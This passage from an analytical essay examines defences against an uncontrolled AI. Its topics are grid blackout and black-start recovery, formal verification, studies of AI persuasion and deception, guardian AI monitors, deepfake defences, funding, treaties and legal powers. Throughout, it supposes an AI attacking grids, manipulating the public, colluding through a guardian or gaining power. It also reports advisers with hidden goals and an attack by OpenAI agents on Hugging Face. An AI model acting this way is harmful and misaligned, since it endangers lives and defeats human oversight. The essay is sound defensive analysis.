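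Most modern societies can get through a few days without electricity, though some people will die. Hospitals have generators, towns have some water in tanks, and households have some food. After a week or two, these reserves begin to run out together. Generators need deliveries of diesel, and the depots that supply it need electricity to pump it. Clean water and working sewers also depend on pumps, so towns soon lose both.

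About one in 1,100 people in Puerto Rico died as a result of the hurricane in the six months after it. At the same rate, about 300,000 people would die across the United States, a terrible disaster but far short of collapse. However, Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, and a whole country without power might get very little help.

People in American debates often cite a much higher figure, that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of the population. It goes back at least to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman took the number from a novel and the chairman of a federal commission said it was in the right range. No modern country has gone through such a year, so the figure is a guess. Ukraine has coped with years of missile attacks on its power stations by rationing electricity and importing equipment, which suggests a country can survive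 for a long time on a fraction of its normal supply.

To cause mass death, an attacker would therefore probably have to keep nearly all the power off across a very large area for months. That requires destroying equipment that is hard to replace, or stopping every attempt to restart the grid. As with nuclear war, an AI that still depended on the grid would have a reason not to do this.

### Restarting from nothing

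Most power stations need electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls. After a complete blackout, engineers begin with a *black start*, using a few stations that can start without outside power, typically hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own diesel engines. These send power along a line to start a larger station. The engineers reconnect customers in small blocks because supply and demand have to match closely at every moment. If they add too much demand at once, the recovering grid can collapse again. Finally, they join the separate powered areas.

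Spain and Portugal managed this within a day, with help from France and Morocco, which still had power. Other grids might not do so well. In the Texas storm of 2021, the grid came within minutes of complete collapse, and more than half of the generators reserved for a black start had failures at some point.

Restarting a grid during an attack is harder still, because engineers can't be sure that their screens are accurate or that a repaired computer will stay repaired. In a 2018 DARPA exercise, researchers and utility workers restarted a small, isolated grid on Plum Island in New York while a team of hackers tried to stop them. But a national grid is far bigger, and exercises like this are rare. Engineers would also have little time, because the batteries that run a substation's controls usually last less than a day.

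Large transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, are the hardest equipment to replace. They weigh hundreds of tons and are often built to order, and a new one commonly takes two to four years to arrive. A spare already in storage can be installed much faster. In a 2012 test, the US government and its partners moved three spares from St Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week.

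There is no public case of hackers destroying a large transformer. But if an AI could disable protective relays, as the Kyiv hackers tried to, and do so at many substations at once, whether the blackout lasted weeks or years might depend on the number of spare transformers.

### Proving that a program is safe

A better long-term defence would be software with no flaws. One way to get close is *formal verification*, the kind of mathematical proof that could also protect parts of nuclear command.

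A small controller at a substation might operate a breaker, which connects a line to the grid, and an earthing switch, which connects the line to the ground so that people can work on it safely. If both were closed at once, they would cause a dangerous short circuit, so the controller is programmed to close each one only if the other is open. It accepts four commands: open or close the breaker, and open or close the earthing switch.

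A tester could try sequences of commands, but there are over a trillion different sequences of just 20. A proof covers them all, whatever their length:

1. At the start, both devices are open, so the controller is safe.
2. Suppose it is safe at some later moment. An "open" command cannot leave both devices closed. A "close" command works only if the other device is open, so it cannot leave both closed either.
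3. Every command therefore leaves the controller safe, and so does any sequence of commands.

This is true even if a hacker has taken over the control room and can send any command. But the proof assumes that the controller runs the program as written and knows the real position of each device. It also covers only the rule the engineer wrote down. A hacker could still black out the town by opening the breaker, which the rule allows. They could also open and close it rapidly, as in the Aurora test. To prevent that, the engineer would have to add another rule, such as a minimum delay before the breaker can close again.

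Verified code has withstood real attackers. In a DARPA project in the 2010s, engineers installed the verified seL4 system on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls.

### Will every utility get there in time?

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that computer security will eventually favour the defender very strongly. At first, an attacker with an AI that nobody else has could find many flaws. But once everyone can use AI to find bugs and verify code, developers can find the flaws before releasing a program. He expects the only remaining bugs to be those that arise because people's intentions are hard to state exactly and those in programs where security doesn't matter much. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

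The falling rate of bugs he cites is weak evidence, because it comes from an AI-compiled survey and assumes top-quality security techniques. His theoretical argument is stronger. It fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders win once they can find every flaw, and Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed developer can fix hundreds of flaws quickly.

But the power grid may be an exception to his claim about intentions. As the breaker example shows, the commands that cause a blackout are often ones operators need for ordinary work. Telling a harmful sequence of commands from an unusual but necessary one requires a good model of the whole grid, which engineers may not be able to write down fully as rules.

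The more serious problem is how long safe code will take to reach old equipment. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, many of them small. If a utility replaces 5% of its control equipment each year, it will still have 80% of the old equipment after four years, however good the new code is. Simonovich writes that almost nobody has the budget or staff to upgrade everything at once. Better bug-finding does little to relieve those shortages.

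A partial solution is to keep the old equipment and put a small verified device in front of it that blocks forbidden commands. Suppose a country has 50,000 substations and a crew can fit one device in a day. With 200 crews, the installation would take 250 working days, or about a year. Design, testing and approval would come first and might take another year or two. This is much faster than replacing everything, but it would still be too late to stop an attack in 2027.

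Preventing a national collapse doesn't require every small utility to have perfect defences. A town that loses its own network does not usually bring down its neighbours, which can send help. The large transmission companies, the black-start stations and the suppliers whose software many utilities share matter far more, and governments could pay to protect those first. Buterin may therefore be right about the most important parts of the grid years before he is right about the rest.

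### What a utility should be able to show

A utility that claims to be ready should be able to demonstrate four things:

- **Time to patch.** The useful figure is the time until the last exposed machine is safe, not the average. US rules for the high-voltage grid already require companies to review new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or plan another way to reduce the risk. An attacker who moves within hours would not wait 70 days, so equipment that can be reached from outside needs a limit of a few days, or no outside connection.
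- **Tested isolation.** The utility should disconnect its control network from everything else and run normally for at least a week, with skilled testers trying to get in. Staff should also practise operating substations by hand.
- **Restart exercises.** US rules require a test of each black-start generator at least once every three years, but a generator that starts is only the beginning of a recovery. Britain has set a standard for the whole process, which takes effect at the end of December 2026. Its grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. Exercises should assume that hackers are still in the system and that no neighbouring grid can help.
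- **Spare parts.** Each region needs enough spare transformers, relays and controllers to restore water, hospitals, fuel and food supplies, with a tested plan for moving them. It also needs clean copies of its control software that no network can reach.

If an attack became possible in early 2027, a utility that began preparing now could have separated its networks and rehearsed manual operation, but a transformer ordered today could not have arrived. If an attack became possible only in 2030, the transformer would probably have arrived, and verified devices could be protecting the most important substations.

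## Defences against information warfare

Information warfare, the last attack named on the 2022 list, kills nobody by itself. An uncontrolled AI would use it to stop a society from recognising an attack or agreeing to resist it, which could make the other defences useless. The AI would not have to convince most people of anything, because delaying the response would also help the attack. If infections double every four days, an outbreak grows eightfold during a 12-day public argument about whether the disease is real.

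The AI could persuade people in individual conversations, run many fake accounts to make a fringe opinion look common, or impersonate officials. It could also bias the answers of an assistant that people already trust, which may be the hardest method to notice. Deceiving the people who handle nuclear warnings is a special case with its own defences.

### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected about 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such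 conversation. The paper estimates that a model using every technique that worked would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Giving a model personal details about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims don't seem to explain why these set-ups were more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The researchers improved a small open-weight model until it persuaded about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so restricting the biggest companies' models can't contain this ability.

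*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises research by Hause Lin and colleagues on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their support moved by two or three points. Effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American, and reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The effects may have differed because people are harder to persuade on questions they have thought about for years. If so, people might be easier to persuade about a new disease or an unexplained blackout, which hardly anyone would have thought about before.

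By 2026, AI could out-persuade experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, and the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

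These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third remained. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would matter to an attacker who needed a population to stay passive for years, but not to one who needed people to hesitate for two weeks.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. An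 attacker might therefore find it easier to get existing sceptics to protest than to create new ones.

The best evidence on quiet influence comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored title, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance. When the chatbot also tried to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored title, and participants identified the promoted books with less than 10% accuracy. The book was free, and people may be more careful with more important decisions.

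### From paid experiments to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. The debates lasted a median of 14 minutes, without interruption from friends, newspapers or rival campaigns. Outside a survey, most people would close the chat. People also risk much less by signing a petition than by refusing a vaccine or defying an evacuation order.

But there are reasons to expect larger effects outside the experiments. People may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, whereas an assistant may have given its user good advice many times. In the debating experiments, AI's advantage over human debaters was also somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

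The number of people an AI can reach probably matters more than how persuasive it is. If a campaign gets 2% of adults into a conversation and moves each of them by ten points, the national average shifts by 0.2 points. An assistant that half of all adults use would shift it by 0.5 points if it moved each user by only one point. An uncontrolled AI that had taken over a popular assistant would already have an audience, while one starting from outside would need accounts, stolen identities or access to somebody else's system. Even if defenders can't make people more resistant to persuasion, they can make all of these harder to get.

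### Proving who is speaking

Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers in 2024 and found that people identified deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Proof of a file's origin avoids the need to judge whether it looks or sounds real. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record, called Content Credentials, of where a file came from and how it has been edited. Google's Pixel 10 phone does this for the photos it takes.

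The record shows which device a file came from, but not whether the scene in front of the lens was real. A missing record also means little while most genuine pictures don't have one. Platforms also don't reliably show viewers this information. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. Signing emergency warnings is a narrower but more promising use. Governments could be signing every warning within months, without waiting for the public to buy new cameras, though phones and platforms would have to check the signature and display the result.

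Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Most platforms ask for a phone number, but attackers can buy numbers on an illegal market. Researchers at Cambridge University found in 2025 that verifying one false account by text message cost about $0.10 with a British number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At those prices, a well-funded AI could still afford a million accounts, which would cost about $100,000 with British numbers and almost $5 million with Japanese ones. Passport checks would be much harder to beat, but they would shut out people without documents and endanger dissidents. An attacker could also still rent accounts from real people.

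Platforms also look for accounts that act together, such as by posting at the same moments or sharing a device. Meta estimated in early 2025 that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users were fake, or roughly 90 million accounts. The estimate depends on Meta's ability to recognise the fakes it samples. AI makes fakes harder to recognise because it can give every account its own opinions and prose style. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, and the forum's users learned of it only when the researchers told the moderators. Detection based on shared computers, payments and phone numbers should hold up better than detection based on wording.

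A simple defence against impersonation is for the person who receives an unusual request to hang up and call back on a number they already had, which doesn't require anyone to spot a fake. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every colleague was a deepfake. That year a Ferrari executive exposed an impersonator of the company's chief executive by asking which book he had recently recommended. In 2025 somebody used an imitation of Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers.

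Knowing how a person talks gives little protection against imitation. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a cross-section of 948 British people rated AI imitations of public figures' answers on the television programme *Question Time* as more authentic than the real answers. Calling the person back works however good the imitation is, unless the attacker also controls the phone network. For the most serious orders, officials need a second channel or a meeting in person. There is no good public data on how many offices require call-backs, or how often staff skip them when the caller sounds angry and important.

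### Warnings and corrections

Even a general warning can make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that AI models may be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48.1% without significantly lowering their trust in AI. However, about half the effect remained, and the warning may stop working if people see it every day.

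AI can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that after talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, people were about 20% less confident in it, and that the change lasted at least two months. The same team later found that models could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

An attacker could also weaken corrections by damaging the reputation of their source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had a language model correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, but this was after one message, and an AI with thousands of accounts could send many more.

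### Buterin's personal AI

Vitalik Buterin thinks each person should have an AI to help them resist a superhuman persuader. It would run on their own device, be loyal to them, and be only slightly less capable than the persuader. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumours on the user's phone, but describes such efforts as scattered pilots. He also wants a less centralised information system, so that no single network reaches everybody.

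*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly. It gave 120 people four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser to help. Some advisers had a hidden goal, which they achieved 65.4% of the time. When a weaker guardian model read the conversation and sent the person private advice, the hidden advisers' success rate fell to 30.4%. In separate simulations, where other AIs played the people, hidden advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a guardian, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser.

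This result supports Buterin's argument, since the guardian did not need to be as capable as the persuader. But both models in the human trial were from Google's Gemini family, one generation apart, and people fear a much larger gap. A persuader with time to prepare could also study the guardian and find out what it misses.

The guardian also raised false alarms. With honest advisers, it reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If one conversation in a thousand were manipulative, then at the trial's rates a guardian watching a thousand conversations would prevent 0.35 bad decisions and about 86 good ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the guardian would be worth using only where at least about one conversation in five was manipulative. Some of the mistakes it caused were mild, since people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually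 offered it particular files instead.

The way a guardian tool warns people also matters. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested four designs of a browser tool on 150 people. Only a simple alert at the moment of manipulation clearly worked, cutting the rate at which people followed bad recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Asking people to write a response as well had no clear benefit. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the alert seems to have changed their behaviour without teaching them to recognise manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) warns of a "protective honeypot", in which alerts reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative AI when they should leave.

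Buterin accepts that universal adoption would be very hard to achieve within a few years and would protect politicians, civil servants and key programmers first. False alarms are less of a problem for this group. A minister deciding whether to shut the airports is a likelier target than someone planning a holiday, and a manipulated decision would do far more harm than a needlessly cautious one. A government could equip a few thousand officials within a year. Protecting them would work for measures they can carry out themselves, such as buying respirators or disconnecting a control network. It would do much less for a quarantine, which fails if the public believes the disease is a hoax.

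### Who builds and controls the guardian

Participants in the warden trial rated their trust in the guardian at 3.9 out of 5, and the guardian changed their decisions even when the adviser was honest. An uncontrolled AI would benefit from having such a trusted and influential guardian on its side. The risk that a guardian might secretly help the attacker is part of the wider problem of trusting defensive AI, but a guardian can also fail without colluding.

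Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, notes that a company could use its chatbot to promote the parties it prefers, or sell influence to advertisers. Before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote.

Outsiders can also corrupt the answers without altering the model. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes how a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a fake blog post that claimed he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. By the next day, ChatGPT and two Google tools had repeated parts of the story to users, but Claude had not.

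Ordinary assistants were still unreliable sources of voting information before the American elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers working for a non-profit put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made somebody miss a deadline or a required step. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit said the ordinary website gave comparable results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot.

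The same chatbots can reliably reject older falsehoods. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that the Brennan Center for Justice found leading chatbots rejecting well-known theories about vote-rigging even when users kept insisting. Chatbots have more trouble with new falsehoods. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes how three AI tools repeated an unfounded allegation, with the marks of a Russian campaign, against a Senate candidate. Once fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the tools cited them. In the first hours of an attack, when people would most need good advice, there would be no fact-checks to cite.

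Asking several AIs, as Buterin says many officials already do, is only a partial defence. If three chatbots each gave wrong answers 13.9% of the time and erred independently, at least two would be wrong at once about 5% of the time. But chatbots draw on the same web, so one planted story can mislead them all. An official's guardian should therefore come from a different developer than the assistant it watches and have a list of trusted sources that no web page can change.

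### Getting people to believe a true warning

Nearly every other defence works only if certain people believe what they are told. Health officials must trust a report of an unfamiliar virus before anyone is ill, essential workers must accept that they need their respirators, and grid engineers must believe a call telling them to disconnect. An AI could undermine these defences by spreading doubt, or by sending so many false alarms that people stop listening. Air filters and automatic software updates depend much less on belief once they are running, which is a further reason to prefer them, but voters and managers still have to be persuaded to pay for them beforehand.

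Correcting a false warning can be slow even when no enemy is involved. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones an alert of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Exercises could measure delays like this one. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Exercise | Sign of readiness |
|---|---|
| Testers with cloned voices give officials urgent orders, without notice | At least 95% call back first, and no order takes effect without two people |
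| An agency sends volunteers a real drill warning while testers send a forged one | Nine in ten know which is real within 30 minutes |
| Testers run several hundred harmless accounts with a platform's permission | The platform finds most of them within a day |
| Testers ask popular assistants about a new drill event every hour | All give the official advice within two hours |
| Skilled persuaders who have studied the guardian AI try to steer officials | They rarely succeed, and officials still accept good advice |

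Requiring two people to act on each order matters more than the 95% chance that an official calls back to check it. If 20 officials each received a forged order and could act alone, the chance that all of them would call back would be 36%. If each order needed two people who checked independently, the chance that none of the 20 forged orders would get through would be 95%.

The drill with forged warnings should use volunteers, because tricking the whole public would damage the trust the drill is meant to test. Testers of the guardian AI should count manipulative tactics separately from changed decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, makes this distinction. It is needed because people can resist a trick they never noticed, as the browser-tool trial shows.

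Governments could be using call-backs, signed warnings and guardians for key officials by the end of 2027. A personal AI for everyone would take much longer, and the persuasive skill it is supposed to counter already exists.

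## Law, money and international agreement

Factories could make reusable respirators for every essential worker within a year or two, but stockpiles still mainly serve health workers. So far, this meets only the first part of the hypothesis that the defence can and will be built.

One obstacle is that those who pay for a defence may get little of the benefit. The 2022 reply named three others: the threat is still hypothetical, some defences need many countries to cooperate, and defenders must obey the law.

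### Paying for everyone's protection

The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) estimates that future pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. In 2021 the same panel, which advises the G20 group of large economies, recommended $15 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. This funding would pay for itself if it prevented 2.2% of the losses.

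A country acting alone has less financial reason to pay than all countries have together. Suppose the $15 billion prevented a tenth of the losses, or $70 billion a year, and one country paid 5% of the cost and received 5% of the benefit. It would pay $750 million and gain $3.5 billion. But if it stopped paying and the programme shrank by 5%, it would save $750 million and lose only $175 million of protection, and the same would be true of every other country of that size.

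This can't be the whole explanation. In its first report, the panel promised governments a return of 300 to one, according to REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (University of Leeds, 2026). At that rate, a country that paid for everything alone and received 5% of the benefit would still get back $15 for each dollar. Either governments don't believe the figure, or they care little about losses that may fall after the next election.

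There is some reason to doubt that preparedness, as usually measured, protects countries from pandemics. Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect* cites research in which standard measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful link with how countries fared against Covid-19. Trust in government was more closely linked with how they fared.

### Paying before the disaster

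Donors tend to pay for preparedness after a disaster and then lose interest. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that international spending on epidemic preparedness and response rose from $180 million in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, then fell to $480 million by 2017. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave poorer countries $37.8 billion for the health response to Covid-19 and $1.8 billion for pandemic preparedness. The preparedness funding averaged $0.9 billion a year, 6% of what the G20 panel recommended.

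The neglect has since returned. Global health aid fell by 21%, and the United States cut its share by about 67% in 2025, according to the World Health Summit's *Without a comprehensive approach and investments in global health*. In 2022 the US government committed $577 million to centres to develop drugs against several dangerous families of viruses, but it ended the funding in 2025, according to News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026). Drugs that work against a whole family of viruses are among the few medicines that could be ready before an AI designed a new disease. In July 2026 a federal report estimated that US work on medical countermeasures needed a further $66.9 billion through fiscal year 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026).

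Governments spend heavily to prepare for hypothetical attacks when they regard them as military. The World Health Summit puts world military spending in 2024 at $2.718 trillion. The G20 High Level Independent Panel wants richer countries to spend 0.5 to 1% of their security budgets on biosecurity and related work. Half a percent of world military spending would be about $13.6 billion a year.

Much less public money goes to studying dangerous AI. The US government's AI safety centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

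Companies and philanthropists add to this, but nobody publishes a reliable total. In April 2026 Anthropic offered defenders up to $100 million worth of free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It therefore offered far more support for finding flaws than for helping volunteers fix them. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience". It did not say at the time how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

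### Agreements that need many countries

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to make countries share samples and genetic data from new pathogens quickly, and share the resulting vaccines fairly. In December 2021, countries decided to negotiate it. In May 2025 they approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025). But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on exactly how this sharing would work. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

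In this dispute, poorer countries want firm guarantees that if they share data now, they will get vaccines later. Some want a closed database whose users must first sign a contract with the WHO. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to the WHO, but they argue that conditions on the data would slow research, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). The United States has left the WHO and is making separate deals with individual countries.

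Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an annex to the WHO's pandemic agreement, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and the new target is May 2027. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after it was adopted. If countries meet the new target and the pandemic agreement then takes as long, it would take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after they decided to negotiate it.

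Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's direct control, have gone even more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. They chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the governments left open whether the rules would be binding. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the convention governing the Geneva talks works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

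Such rules could leave an uncontrolled AI fewer weapons to take over, although they would not bind the AI itself. However, the countries objecting to them are the ones that would have to give up the most.

A majority of governments can agree a treaty without the countries that oppose it. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited other governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it about 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours began to leave because they feared an invasion.

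It makes sense to prefer defences that do not need every country to take part. DNA screening could work well if a few large markets required it, and cleaning the air in a building protects the people inside whatever other countries do. Restraint on making mirror bacteria has so far held without a treaty, probably because hardly anybody wants to make them.

### The year 2000 problem

Governments and companies have sometimes prepared in time. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Few serious failures occurred when the date came, although the United States could not process some spy-satellite data for a few hours.

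Sceptics point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Part of the money was probably wasted. But those countries used software that suppliers had repaired for customers elsewhere, and many relied less on computers.

Several things made the Year 2000 computer repairs possible. Everyone knew the deadline, and no politician could postpone it. Most of the work did not need a treaty. Banks had a reason to pay for repairs because ignoring the problem would damage their own business. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. In October 1998 Congress also gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed about their readiness, which made it easier to share information about faults and repairs.

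Nobody knows the date by which defences against an uncontrolled AI must be ready, and the AI would look for whatever the engineers had missed. Governments can recreate some of the other conditions by setting legal deadlines, such as the October 2027 deadline in the American policy on DNA screening, and by making the owners of a power grid or an AI model pay for harm they could have prevented.

### What a lawful defender may not do

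If a trustworthy AI discovered that an uncontrolled one had copied itself onto thousands of hijacked computers, the trustworthy AI's legal options would depend on who was operating it. The details vary by country, but the main limits are similar.

| Operator | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' computers with their consent | Break into the attacker's computers or anyone else's |
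| Police | Seize servers and money with a court's permission | Act before there is evidence of a crime, or abroad without the other country's consent |
| Army | Attack foreign targets in a conflict, within the laws of war | Usually, enforce the law at home; enter another country's computers without risking escalation |
| Intelligence service | Operate secretly abroad | Usually, arrest people; act at home without special legal authority |

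None of these could easily stop an AI that gained power without breaking any law, for example by persuading people or running profitable businesses.

Shutting down an AI is much simpler when its owner consents. In July 2026 OpenAI could shut down its own agents without asking a court. But another owner might believe its AI was safe, or even want it to take over, and outsiders would then need legal power to overrule that owner. Amodei wants Congress to create a power to block the training or use of dangerous models under certain conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

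Even a clear legal power can take time to use. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. The hackers had left hidden programs on many servers so they could return. On 9 April, 38 days later, a Texas court allowed the FBI to delete these programs from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them. The operation did not repair the flaws. By comparison, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days.

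Lawful defenders have money, staff and public authority, and companies usually obey court orders. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline paid hackers a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and within a month the FBI used a warrant to seize about $2.3 million of it. An uncontrolled AI that rented computers or hired laboratory staff would depend on businesses that a government could order to stop serving it.

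These advantages matter most when defenders have months to act, and much less when an attack is over in days. Legislators could make them more useful in a fast attack by agreeing emergency procedures in advance, including how police forces would work together across borders. They would have to be careful, because powers broad enough to remove an AI from everybody's computers would also be easy to abuse.

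### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defences early even if nothing prevented them. Commenting on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, meaning delusions that long chatbot conversations seem to cause or worsen. He also asked why nobody had built one beforehand if defensive AI always stays ahead. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had neither shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, nor invested heavily in fast defences.

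The first example is a good one because the technology was almost ready. In 2024, GPT-4 could already make people less confident in conspiracy theories. But few people had foreseen the new harm, and there was no obvious customer to pay for the remedy.

The example about gain-of-function research is weaker, because in May 2025, two months before Yudkowsky's comment, an American executive order halted federal funding for the most dangerous such work. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and it didn't close any laboratories.

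Other defences were introduced before the harm they were meant to prevent. DNA companies began screening orders although nobody had started an epidemic with synthetic DNA, and AI companies added biological safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. In these cases, a few companies could act by themselves at moderate cost, and the public would have blamed them for a disaster. Yudkowsky's example therefore generalises best to protections that no one in particular is responsible for, such as clean air in shared buildings. He could fairly reply that the early defences also had gaps, and that a defence started early may still not be ready when it is needed.

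In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that staff at an AI company would want to build defences because they don't want to die. He said they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and compare its list with one from human experts. He thought a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, expected the company's leaders to trust their AI and worry instead about competitors and terrorists.

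### Slowing AI to gain time

If people can't deploy defences faster, they could try to delay the attack. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the danger.

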